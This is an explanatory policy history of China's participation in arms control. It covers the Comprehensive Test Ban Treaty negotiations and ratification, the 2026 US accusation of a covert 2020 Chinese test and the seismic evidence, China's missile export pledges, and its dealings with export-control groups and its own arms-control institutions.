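China conceded most of this point. The treaty allows a member to cite data from its own satellites and sensors if it gathered the data in line with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. China interpreted this condition as ruling out espionage.

China had its greatest success in the negotiations on the vote needed to send inspectors. It had first objected to on-site inspections and then tried to make them hard to start. The United States wanted a "red light" rule, under which an inspection would go ahead unless the 51-member Executive Council voted to stop it. China wanted a "green light" rule, which required the council to approve each inspection first.

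According to Medeiros, the two governments agreed between themselves near the end of the talks that an inspection would need 30 votes, halfway between a simple majority of 26 and a two-thirds majority of 34. They based the agreement on a Chinese compromise formula. American officials saw China's detailed work on the deadlock as a sign that it could contribute to arms control. The rule protects an accused state much better than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, where an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote against it. Under the test ban, 22 members can prevent an inspection by abstaining.

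China had given up the exemption that might have allowed it to test again, but had kept its main protection against unwanted inspections. India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, then blocked the finished text in Geneva. Australia took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with China voting in favour.

### Pressure from Japan and Central Asia

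The other nuclear powers had informally paused testing for several years. France broke the pause in September 1995 and rejoined it after its last test in January 1996, leaving China as the only country still testing. China had tested in May 1995, days after members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. They had agreed to do so partly because the nuclear powers promised to work for a test ban. At the end of 1995, China opposed a General Assembly resolution that urged all states to stop testing.

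Japan applied the most concrete pressure. It suspended the grant portion of its aid to China after the May 1995 test. In August its parliament passed a resolution of protest, and the government froze grants for the rest of the year. China tested again that August and twice in 1996. Some analysts thought China had called off another test in autumn 1995 to avoid a deeper cut in aid, but there is little evidence for this.

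Most of Japan's aid to China came as cheap loans. Japan considered stopping them after China's nuclear test in July 1996, which would have been its strongest form of financial pressure, but did not. Chinese leaders still had reason to think that further tests would put the loans at risk. After China announced a testing moratorium and signed the treaty, the two governments began negotiating a new loan package of about $5.3 billion. In March 1997 Japan said it would restore the grants.

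Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan lie west of China's test site at Lop Nor, in the Xinjiang desert. Protesters gathered at Chinese embassies in these countries between 1994 and 1996, and officials from all three governments formally complained about possible environmental damage. In early July 1996 President Jiang Zemin said that China understood these concerns, but that there was no evidence of harm. China carried out its last declared test on 29 July and announced its moratorium the same day.

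In the announcement, the government said it was acting partly in response to appeals from the many states without nuclear weapons. That explanation flattered the government, but Gill and Medeiros also give great weight to international opinion. China had called for nuclear disarmament for decades, and refusing the treaty would have set it against nearly all the developing countries it claimed to speak for. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later used the case to support his theory that governments can act out of a wish for approval. The treaty offered China no money, and its members, unlike those of the Montreal Protocol, did not threaten to stop trading with states that stayed out.

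### Diplomats against weapons scientists

China's Foreign Ministry mainly supported the treaty, while the armed forces and the institutes that designed nuclear weapons had deep reservations. The officers and scientists said that China was "not technically ready" and needed more tests first, but they did not reject a ban in principle.

Some people broke with this pattern. Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said in early 1996 that China would not sign unconditionally, and called the American demand for a ban on all nuclear explosions "unreasonable". Zou Yunhua, a serving military officer who worked on the negotiations, wrote in 1994 that a ban was inevitable.

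The Foreign Ministry argued that China's reputation as a responsible great power was at stake, and that a constructive position would give Chinese diplomats more room for manoeuvre. It also argued that signing would strengthen the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons and encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further, and that a calmer international situation would help China's economy. Sha Zukang, China's ambassador at the talks, was especially active in making this case to military leaders.

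The leadership sided with the diplomats and rejected the military's recommendation to continue testing. It justified the decision on the basis of China's national interests, and Gill and Medeiros found no sign that the leaders had come to believe states must build security together. In the moratorium announcement, the government praised the nuclear programme's soldiers and scientists at length, apparently to soothe the losing side.

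The argument may have been more about timing than about whether to sign. Chinese leaders had said from the start of the talks that they wanted a treaty by the end of 1996, so Gill and Medeiros infer that the leaders had accepted the idea by 1993 or earlier. They may have expected to keep testing until the treaty took effect, or to use an exemption for peaceful explosions. Either would have meant giving up much less than the final text required.

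### Did China finish its tests first?

China's critics can still say that it signed only when it no longer needed to test. China conducted six tests from June 1994 to July 1996, more than double its average rate. Two were in July and August, months in which it had never tested before. In early June 1996 China announced that it would stop after one more test, and soon afterwards it dropped its main objections to the treaty. Gill and Medeiros think its demands over peaceful explosions and inspections probably helped delay the talks while it continued testing.

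The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it. Negotiators often hold back concessions until the end, and governments had agreed to finish in 1996. The burst of testing was also less unusual than the average suggests. China had tested at almost exactly the same rate in the 38 months from October 1975, when it conducted nine tests with no treaty in prospect.

Later claims about China's warheads also suggest that it had less need to continue testing. In 1999 the Cox Report, produced by a committee of the US Congress, alleged that China had stolen information on several American warheads, including the advanced W-88. China denied this and said that by the 1980s it had mastered the neutron bomb and warhead miniaturisation on its own. How much China stole, if anything, remains disputed. But both sides called China's designs advanced, and they had opposite reasons for doing so, which makes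 the claim more believable.

China therefore gave up less under the treaty by choosing when to stop testing, but it still gave up something. Its weapons scientists were asking for more tests when the leadership overruled them, and a ban would prevent them from fully testing any later design. This limit applies only to new designs. The treaty does not stop China from building more weapons, and China has greatly enlarged its arsenal since then without announcing another test.

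### Why China has not ratified

The need for all 44 named states to ratify makes it easy for China to wait. The negotiators chose states that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors, and China, Russia and Britain had insisted on a rule that would include India. Nine are still missing:

- China, the United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- Russia has signed, but withdrew its ratification.
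- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

The US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority. By 2000 China's government had sent the treaty to its legislature, which has never ratified it. Many observers conclude that China is waiting for the United States to ratify. This fits China's earlier conduct, since it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day as the United States, but Beijing has not made American ratification a formal condition.

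China could have ratified without waiting for the United States. Britain and France did so in 1998, and Russia followed in 2000, after the US Senate had rejected the treaty. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification to match the American position, but said it would not test unless the United States did. Until then, China and the United States had been the only two of the five recognised nuclear powers that had not ratified, so Russia's withdrawal gives China less reason to be embarrassed about its delay.

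Delaying ratification also leaves China freer to respond if the United States resumes testing. Ratifying would earn China some credibility and have few other immediate drawbacks, since it would not have to admit inspectors until the treaty came into force.

China has taken part in the treaty's monitoring system, but unevenly. The network has 307 working facilities out of a planned 337, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that runs it. China agreed to host eleven stations and a laboratory, but the CTBTO did not certify the first Chinese station until December 2016. In 2020 the US State Department accused China of often blocking data from its stations. The CTBTO said data from the five certified Chinese stations had stopped in 2018 and resumed in August 2019, after it agreed contracts with the operators. China has no binding duty to send the data until the treaty is in force,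 so even a deliberate interruption would not have breached it.

### The accusation of February 2026

On 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired, the United States accused China of holding a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and trying to hide it. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, made the accusation at the Conference on Disarmament and also said that China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. *US says new nuclear deal should include China* (Larson and Tandon, 2026) reports that China's ambassador, Shen Jian, called the American remarks irresponsible and criticised American threats to resume testing.

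The organisation in Vienna said the same day that it had found no event on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that later analysis had not changed that finding (CTBTO, 2026). Its network can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The finding is therefore evidence against a test of that size or larger, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

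On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a disturbance of magnitude 2.75 from Lop Nor, about 450 miles away. He saw very little chance that it was anything but a single explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR that the balance of different seismic waves was consistent with an explosion, but that a natural event was still possible because the signal was weak and came from only one station (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

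The CTBTO then said it had recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart. Their estimated locations were about 60 kilometres apart. Both events were far below the level at which the network can identify a nuclear test, and the CTBTO concluded that these data alone could not show the cause with confidence. Two events are also hard to reconcile with Yeaw's account of one explosion, although location estimates for such weak signals can be very inaccurate.

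A tester can weaken the seismic signal by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) estimates that a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide an explosion of roughly 1,000 tonnes. The Soviet Union once concealed a test from foreign seismic stations this way. But in hard rock, radioactive gas may leak through cracks and reveal the explosion.

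Kitov also searched the network's records from 21–23 June 2020 for weak signals resembling those of known events in the region. He found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most happened between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. and near places with a history of seismic activity, so he thinks mining and other industry probably caused the majority. Analysts have not checked these automatic results, and Kitov does not identify any of the events as a nuclear test. His study shows that the standard bulletins miss many small events in the region, so the American claim is possible, but the study does not show that it is likely.

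China has repeatedly denied the charge. Its Foreign Ministry called it "completely groundless", and its embassy in Washington said the United States was inventing a pretext for its own tests, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. President Donald Trump had already said he wanted to resume testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, so his government could use the accusation to justify new tests. That motive is a reason to ask for stronger evidence, but it does not explain the seismic signals.

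Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told NPR that satellite images show China expanding its test site at Lop Nor. This expansion does not prove that China has conducted a nuclear test, because the United States also uses its old test tunnels for plutonium experiments that the ban permits.

The public evidence is too weak to establish that China exploded a nuclear device in 2020. If it did, it broke its moratorium and very probably its duty as a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The treaty would allow inspectors to visit the site and drill for radioactive debris, but only once it is in force, and neither China nor the United States, which made the accusation, has ratified it.

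On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

The United States and China have also discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. In October 2026 CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reported that the talks were informal and at an early stage, and that Chinese officials had raised the idea first, according to one unnamed source. The talks had covered nuclear laboratories, and the United States was willing to discuss test sites as well. A guided tour of Lop Nor would probably not settle what happened in 2020 unless China also let the visitors take underground samples.

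## Missile pledges and export-control clubs, 1987 to today

China took part in the test ban talks and won some of what it wanted, but the founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) did not consult it about the missile export rules they announced in April 1987. For years afterwards, China and the United States argued over how far China would follow these voluntary guidelines. Repeatedly, American officials concluded that Chinese firms had sold missile goods, Washington imposed or threatened sanctions, China made a promise, and Washington lifted the penalty.

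### What the missile regime restricts

The regime's founders wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, so they set the threshold at missiles able to deliver 500 kilograms to a distance of 300 kilometres. According to Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, they chose 500 kilograms because intelligence agencies thought a country's first nuclear weapon would weigh at least that much, and 300 kilometres because it was the range of the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history.

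The regime divides goods into two categories, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. Category I covers complete missiles above the threshold, their major subsystems, and the means of producing them. Members should almost never export the missiles or subsystems, and should never export the means of producing them. Category II covers parts, propellants, materials and launch equipment, which members may export after checking each case. In 1993 the members extended the presumption against exports to smaller missiles meant to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The regime does not cover piloted aircraft.

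Chen (1994), in *The Need for a Greater Chinese Role in Missile Non-Proliferation Issues*, defended China's view. Experts from the seven founding states had settled the technical limits among themselves, and China regarded some of the restricted missiles as battlefield weapons. Chen also thought it naive to expect governments to treat voluntary guidelines as a treaty. According to Huang (2012), in *Bridging the gap*, Chinese officials also complained that the regime restricted missiles, in which developing countries had invested heavily, while its members went on selling combat aircraft that could do the same job.

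Wolfsthal replied that a seat at the founding talks would have changed little, because China did not see missile sales as especially dangerous. It had been within range of other countries' missiles for years and had no plans to send forces to the distant regions where missiles were spreading. It worried more about the modern fighters its neighbours were buying. In the late 1980s it had sold Saudi Arabia dozens of DF-3 missiles, with a range of at least 2,500 kilometres. China had not yet made any pledge against such sales, but this one suggests that its differences with the regime's members went beyond hurt pride.

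### The M-11 and the first pledge

The dispute centred on the M-11, which China had designed mainly for export. It reportedly carried 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres. China argued that the guidelines did not apply because this range was below 300 kilometres. The Americans answered that with a lighter load of 500 kilograms, the M-11 would fly more than 300 kilometres. They wanted to judge a missile by this "inherent capability" rather than by its advertised range.

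In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions over M-11 technology sent to Pakistan. Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing that November and obtained an oral promise to follow the MTCR guidelines. China put the promise in writing in February 1992. Baker told reporters that Chinese officials had said the promise would cover the M-11. The officials did not say so in public, although Wolfsthal points out that they knew how the Americans read the guidelines.

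Sources give different dates for the start of the pledge. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, gives November 1991 and February 1992 and calls the pledge tentative, while Chen gives 1 April 1992. Foreign Minister Qian Qichen later dated it to March 1992, after Washington had lifted the sanctions. His account may explain the different dates, because it suggests that China saw its pledge as conditional on the United States acting first.

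On 25 August 1993 the United States imposed sanctions again, after concluding that China was shipping M-11 components to Pakistan. The sanctions affected about $1 billion of American high-technology exports and hurt the satellite makers Hughes and Martin Marietta. Qian called the charges fabricated, and in September China threatened to abandon its commitment to the MTCR. Chen objected that Washington had made itself "judge, jury, and policeman" and that no other MTCR member had followed its lead.

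Wolfsthal suspected that China had sent the parts in response to the 1992 American agreement to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. China considered the sale a breach of a 1982 American promise to limit arms sales to Taiwan, and Chinese officials then refused to discuss Pakistan unless Washington reversed the decision. This refusal shows that they connected the two disputes afterwards. It is weaker evidence about why China made the shipments, since the first M-11 sanctions came more than a year before the F-16 sale.

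### What the 1994 statement covered

Qian and Secretary of State Warren Christopher signed a joint statement in Washington on 4 October 1994. The United States would lift its 1993 sanctions, after which China would not export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms to 300 kilometres. China had therefore accepted the American way of measuring a missile's capability. Its promise was also stricter in one respect than the regime's guidelines, which still allow members to export such missiles in rare cases.

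The US Department of State's *The US and China* (1994) records the two ministers describing the agreement differently at the same press appearance. Christopher called it a "global and verifiable ban" that went beyond the MTCR. Qian said China was reaffirming its March 1992 promise and mentioned no concession. Wolfsthal noticed that neither Qian nor his aides named the M-11. The statement also provided for no inspections or reporting to verify the ban.

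The treatment of missile parts was a more serious gap, because the American sanctions had concerned parts. *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (Scherr, 1994) reports that Christopher said the ban covered missiles and their components. But the sentence containing the ban refers only to missiles. Components could be covered only by a later sentence, in which both governments reaffirmed their commitments to the regime's "Guidelines and parameters". The list of controlled parts is in a separate document, the Annex.

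American officials gave different accounts of whether China had accepted the Annex. Kan cites a 1996 State Department fact sheet that said China had committed itself to controls consistent with both the guidelines and the Annex. According to a September 2000 Senate committee report she also cites, the department told Congress that China had accepted the guidelines but not the Annex. Presidents Jiang Zemin and Bill Clinton renewed the commitment at their 1997 summit, but the text published by the Acronym Institute again mentions only the guidelines and parameters. If China did not accept the Annex, it agreed to show restraint in exporting missile parts without agreeing which parts this covered.

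China gained from the 1994 statement because the lifting of the sanctions allowed it to buy American satellites worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China and Arms*.

### Satellite launches and the pledge of 2000

Space launches gave Washington unusual leverage over China. According to Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, most of the Chinese firms Washington penalised did no business with Americans, so sanctions did them little harm. But China's rocket industry earned money by launching American satellites. A January 1995 agreement allowed it to put 15 American-built satellites into high orbit by the end of 2001.

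The launches also worried Congress. After three Chinese rocket failures destroyed satellites, the satellite manufacturers Hughes and Loral gave Chinese engineers information about rocket design without the licences American law required. The Cox Report of 1999 argued that this information would probably reach China's missile programme, which shared a ministry and a state corporation with the launch business. The United States was therefore offering China launch business that might improve China's own missiles, as a reward for restraint in spreading missile technology.

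The CIA reported that Chinese firms had increased their help to Pakistan's missile programme in the first half of 1999, and had supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. In February 2000 Washington stopped processing licences for satellite launches in China. After months of talks, Clinton and Jiang approved a deal in Brunei that November (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*).

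On 21 November 2000 a Chinese spokesperson said China had no intention of helping any country "in any way" to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The pledge closed much of the gap left in 1994. China promised to publish a list of controlled missile goods, including dual-use items, and to require a licence for each export. It would also look more closely at sales to countries with missile programmes, even when the goods were not on the list.

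Less than an hour later, the State Department announced what the United States would do in return, in a statement reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000). It would resume the satellite licences, discuss extending the launch agreement, and waive the sanctions that American law required for past Chinese sales to Pakistan and Iran. The sales to Pakistan included Category I items, which include complete missiles, major subsystems and production plants. The department did not specify which of these China had sold. It imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian buyers instead of China, but admitted that these would have very little economic effect because of existing sanctions.

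The pledge still had limits. It used the MTCR's range and payload thresholds but did not mention the regime. It covered ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles, which the MTCR also controls. It also applied only to missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, although MTCR members had extended their guidelines to missiles for delivering chemical and biological weapons seven years earlier.

China probably had other motives besides the satellite trade. One American official thought Beijing was partly repaying the administration for persuading Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations that autumn. Congress had also considered a bill that would have required sanctions on Chinese missile exporters, and its supporters intended to try again.

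In September 2001 Washington imposed new missile sanctions, which cancelled the offer of more launches and barred satellite exports to China. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2003) recorded no commercial satellite launches by China after 2000. China still published the promised regulations on 25 August 2002, after the launch trade had stopped. Jiang was due to meet President George W. Bush two months later, which gave China another reason to publish them. But the timing is hard to explain if China controlled missile exports only in return for satellites.

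### The control list and the refusal at Seoul

Under the 2002 regulations, a company that wants to export a listed missile item applies to the commerce ministry, which has 45 days to review the case and can consult the foreign ministry and the military. If the sale could seriously affect national security, it goes to the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A "catch-all" clause also forbids a company from exporting an unlisted item if it knows, or should know, that the buyer will use it in a weapons programme.

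China's new list was virtually identical to the MTCR's Annex, according to Arms Control Today's *China's Export Controls*. The problem was how officials applied it. When they judged licences for buyers in countries such as Iran, they took a very narrow view of what counted as a military use. They seldom carried out checks before or after a sale, and still relied mainly on foreign intelligence to find illegal sales. In 2004 the government announced for the first time that it had punished two companies, without describing their offences or penalties.

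In 2000 a spokesman at China's Washington embassy saw no "rush" to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and pointed out that others had drawn up its rules without China. The MTCR's Polish chairman, Mariusz Handzlik, later invited China to take part, and in September 2003 China wrote that it was ready to consider applying. Kerr and Boese report in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups* that formal talks began in February 2004. China applied that July.

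The 34 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime met in Seoul on 6–8 October 2004 and did not reach the consensus needed to admit China. Their public statement did not mention China's application. An American official told Arms Control Today (*Missile Regime Puts Off China*) that members doubted whether China's export controls and conduct met the regime's standards. "They're not there yet," the official said. In the preceding weeks, the United States had sanctioned eight Chinese companies, one of them specifically for missile sales. China called the sanctions wrong and said that it enforced its rules strictly.

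The United States was the main opponent, but other members also had doubts. At their September 2005 meeting in Madrid, the members decided not to take up China's application. British and Russian officials gave China more credit for progress than the Americans did, but all the members thought it had much more to do. Ten other applicants had also failed in Seoul, so the regime had not singled China out. In 2026, NTI still listed China's application as under review.

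### The nuclear clubs and the reactors at Chashma

China had more success with the nuclear clubs. The Zangger Committee, which it joined in 1997, asks for safeguards only on the goods supplied and the plant that receives them. The first Chashma reactor in Pakistan, which began operating around 2001, met that standard.

China's nuclear trade with Pakistan did not meet the stricter rule of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because Pakistan would not accept safeguards on all its nuclear plants. China applied to join the group on 26 January 2004, according to Kerr and Boese, though Kan dates the application to May. On 5 May China signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma, and on 28 May the group admitted China. China argued that the contract predated its membership, and the members accepted the exception.

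This argument was legally reasonable, since the group's rules normally exempt contracts that a state signed before joining. But China had signed this one 23 days before joining and, by Kerr and Boese's date, after applying. Zaborsky quotes Gary Milhollin, a critic of the admission, who asked what China was giving up if it could still supply a reactor to Pakistan. The Bush administration publicly supported China, although Zaborsky reports that some of its officials, including John Bolton, privately opposed the move.

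Commercial interest helps explain why the administration took that risk. China planned to spend up to $35 billion on 30 power reactors over a decade, and no market of that size was tied to the missile regime. American officials linked nuclear trade to China's export record and its membership of the group. They also argued that selling reactors would give the United States some influence over China's civilian nuclear industry.

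China then built two more reactors at Chashma and two larger ones near Karachi. It again argued that an older cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered them, though this defence applied much less well to the new reactors. The United States replied that China had not listed these projects among the commitments it declared when it joined the group. The reactors are under safeguards, so the dispute concerns the group's guidelines, not the treaty. China's position became easier to defend politically in 2008, when the group, at American urging, exempted India from the same rule.

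Membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group also gave China a veto over new members. It has opposed India's admission since 2016, on the ground that India has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India joined the MTCR in June 2016, when China's own application had been pending for twelve years.

### The groups China stayed outside

By 2005 China had copied most of the clubs' lists into its own rules, whether or not it belonged to them. Arms Control Today compared them:

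| Club | China's own list in 2005 | China's status |
|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | Similar | Member since 1997 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Similar; revision of dual-use list promised | Member since 2004 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Virtually identical | Applied in 2004, not admitted |
| Australia Group | Biological list identical; chemical list covers the same equipment and 20 more precursors | Not a member |
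| Wassenaar Arrangement | Most military items, in broader and vaguer categories | Not a member |

China had long called for the abolition of the Australia Group's controls on chemical exports, so matching the group's list was a considerable change. Chinese officials say they have consulted the group regularly since 2006. Enforcing the list is a large task. In 2008 China reported 1,855 declared chemical plants, which together with its inspectable sites made up about a third of the world total.

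The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates exports of conventional arms and dual-use technology. Chinese officials told Huang privately that their controls on arms already more or less matched Wassenaar's, and that joining would bring little benefit. They also thought China was unlikely to get in until the missile regime admitted it. The refusal in Seoul therefore also affected China's interest in other clubs.

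Any state can subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct, a political pledge on ballistic missiles, and 143 had done so by 2021. Subscribers report each year on their missile policies and launches, notify each other before a launch, and promise restraint in building missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. China took part in drafting the code but did not subscribe in 2002, saying the talks had not resolved some of its concerns.

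Bondaz, Liu and Maitre (2021) show in *The Hague Code of Conduct and China* that China voted for the United Nations resolutions on the code in 2004, 2005 and 2008 but abstained on those adopted from 2010 to 2020. They attribute China's absence from the code mainly to secrecy. Chinese experts fear that advance notice of missile tests would help foreign governments collect intelligence on them. According to American officials, China tested about 100 ballistic missiles in 2019 and more than 200 in 2020.

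China has accepted a narrower form of launch notification with Russia, a partner it trusts. Under a 2010 agreement, the two countries notify each other of missile launches, but only if the missile has a range above 2,000 kilometres and flies in the other country's direction. Either side can withhold notice in exceptional cases. They renewed the agreement for ten years in December 2020.

### Whether exclusion weakened China's incentive to comply

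Zaborsky argued before the Seoul meeting that the MTCR should admit China. Membership might bring China launch contracts or a part in the International Space Station, which it could lose if its firms broke the rules. Foreign governments would also learn more about Chinese rocket work. Outside the regime, China would have less reason to turn down a profitable sale. In 2012, Huang found some support for this argument. Chinese officials were frustrated that MTCR members had not returned what the officials saw as a gesture of goodwill, and the failed application discouraged them from considering Wassenaar.

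Chinese writing about the regime also gradually became more hostile. Between 2006 and 2013, several Chinese academics still called for stronger export controls at home, some using the European Union as a model. But in 2012 Ren Yuanzhe of China's Foreign Affairs University wrote that the MTCR mainly served developed Western countries, especially the United States. Bondaz and colleagues link this growing cynicism to China's failed application.

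The case against admission is that it would have rewarded China before it enforced its own rules. In 1994 Wolfsthal warned that a member still willing to sell missiles would lower the standard for everyone, and under the consensus rule such a member could also block tighter controls. Zaborsky conceded that China might search for loopholes as a member, as it had with the Pakistani reactors. Membership also did not guarantee the benefits China wanted. Brazil joined hoping to obtain space technology, but the United States then pressed it to curb its launch programme.

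China's later conduct does not clearly support either side. It kept its missile regulations after the refusal, and Bondaz and colleagues find that known exports of complete ballistic missiles became relatively rare after 1994. But sales of parts and technology continued. According to Kan, the Obama administration penalised Chinese entities for weapons proliferation 18 times between 2009 and early 2015, and in 2014 a State Department official still described China's economy as the "primary source of supply" for programmes in Iran and North Korea. The sanctions reflect one government's findings, but Chinese officials privately acknowledged to Huang that enforcement was a problem. They had publicised only four or five penalties by 2012 and seemed unwilling to investigate powerful state companies.

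China was failing to police its exporters before it was refused membership, so exclusion cannot be the main cause of that failure. Exclusion also does not explain why China has not joined the Hague code, since nobody has kept it out. The refusal better explains China's attitude to the clubs, because it removed a reason to seek further memberships and gave Chinese officials an example of compliance that went unrewarded.

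Some Chinese exporters closely tied compliance to reward. For example, after the United States penalised the state arms company NORINCO in December 2004, the company offered to set up an internal compliance programme if Washington lifted the sanctions, but Washington refused.

### China as a controller

In 2005 Chinese officials were drafting a single export-control law to replace separate regulations. The legislature adopted it on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 1 December. The Export Control Law covers military, nuclear and dual-use goods, and related technology and services. It also serves purposes beyond non-proliferation, allowing the government to restrict exports to protect national security and national interests, pursue foreign organisations and individuals that break the rules, and retaliate against a country that abuses export controls to harm China.

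China was still challenging other governments' export controls. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly voted 78 to 53, with 32 abstentions, to adopt a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. It urged states to promote such uses while still meeting their non-proliferation duties, and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. China presented the resolution as a defence of developing countries against unfair restrictions, while the United States and its allies feared it would weaken the existing clubs. The resolution is not binding and did not require any club to change its control list, but it moved the argument to a body in which every state has a vote and the clubs' members are a minority.

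China's most powerful export controls concern rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and weapons. China refines most of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, its commerce ministry began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation. The metals have military uses, but given the timing, retaliation was at least as likely a motive. Exports fell sharply, and some foreign carmakers had to stop production.

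On 9 October 2025 the ministry announced much wider rules. They added five metals and would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for some products made abroad, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. American controls on advanced chips already covered foreign-made goods in a similar way. China was now claiming the power to apply its export laws to other countries' trade, which it had long objected to Washington doing.

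Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed a trade truce. China then suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026. The suspension did not cover the April 2025 licensing requirement.

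## The officials and scientists who made participation possible

When China began requiring export licences for rare earths in 2025, it relied on officials who could draw up a list of controlled goods and judge applications against it. It had hardly anyone with such skills in 1980, when it joined the disarmament talks in Geneva. By 2001 hundreds of officials, officers, scientists and academics worked on arms control, according to Medeiros. Their numbers grew while China was joining most of the treaties, so either change could have led to the other.

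### Staffing the seat in Geneva

Chinese delegates in Geneva had to respond to other governments' proposals, and the Foreign Ministry had no specialists to advise them. In 1982 it set up a disarmament division with five officials, whose background was in international organisations. Small teams in Geneva and New York followed the debates and sent working papers back to Beijing. In 1983 the ministry created the post of disarmament ambassador. Qian Jiadong, the first to hold it, had no experience of arms control, but he had been Zhou Enlai's secretary, and senior political and military leaders trusted him. Several of the division's early diplomats, including Sha Zukang, later ran China's arms control policy.

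The diplomats still needed people who understood weapons. Medeiros traces how other institutions took up the work:

| Institution | Began | Early contribution |
|---|---|---|
| General Staff's intelligence department | About 1982 | Officers who followed the Geneva talks and reported to military leaders |
| National Defence University | Early 1980s | Research on arms control and military strategy |
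| Information centre of the defence industry commission | 1983 | Three to five analysts who assessed foreign proposals |
| Civilian nuclear industry | Mid-1980s | Research on safeguards and export controls |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | Late 1980s | Studies of test limits and verification |
| Aerospace ministry | Late 1980s | Five scientists who studied missile defence and missile exports |

These groups had little contact at first. One retired diplomat told Medeiros that he did not meet the military and defence-industry officials who worked on arms control until his first trip to Geneva. In October 1986 more than 50 specialists met at the seaside resort of Beidaihe, mainly to discuss President Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile defence partly based in space. Nobody from the nuclear weapons or aerospace institutes gave a paper.

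Weapons scientists became much more involved in the 1990s, when the Foreign Ministry regularly called in 30 to 40 experts to discuss major foreign proposals. The test ban talks then required more than two years of coordination between diplomats, weapons laboratories and the armed forces. The secretive missile force took part for the first time.

In autumn 1997, while the government was cutting staff elsewhere, the Foreign Ministry replaced its disarmament division, which had grown to 15 diplomats, with a full department of about 40. The new department had four divisions, one each for nuclear matters, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and conventional arms, and research. Its head also had a higher rank than the old division's head, which helped in arguments with other ministries.

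Universities had also started to train specialists, beginning with a programme at Fudan University in Shanghai in 1991. In August 2001 the government founded the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which it presented as the country's first non-governmental organisation in the field. But the association answered to the Foreign Ministry and had its offices in the ministry's research institute. One of its purposes was to pass official positions to academics who spoke to journalists and foreigners. Its creation suggests that the government had come to value these academics but wanted some control over what they said.

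### Who could block a decision

The Foreign Ministry represented China in negotiations, but it could not stop an arms sale that the top leaders wanted. From the mid-1980s, exports of advanced weapons, or of any weapons to sensitive regions, needed the ministry's clearance. But according to Gill and Medeiros, companies often negotiated the most sensitive deals in secret, and the leaders of the Central Military Commission approved them directly.

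The sale of DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia in the 1980s shows how badly informed the diplomats could be. The foreign ministry's American affairs department had a draft of the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines, but did not know that another part of the ministry was discussing a sale with the Saudis that contradicted those guidelines. Accounts differ on whether the ministry opposed the sale or only asked for changes to limit the damage to relations with Washington and Moscow, but either way it did not get what it wanted.

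Arms companies could also claim to be serving the country's main goal, economic modernisation. Officials of Polytechnologies, an exporter under the General Staff, told the diplomats it was "wrong to sacrifice the number one mission for the sake of foreign affairs". In 1989 the government set up a joint civilian and military body to review arms sales. The Foreign Ministry had a seat, but when members expected foreign opposition to a sale, the ministry's job was to write the justification.

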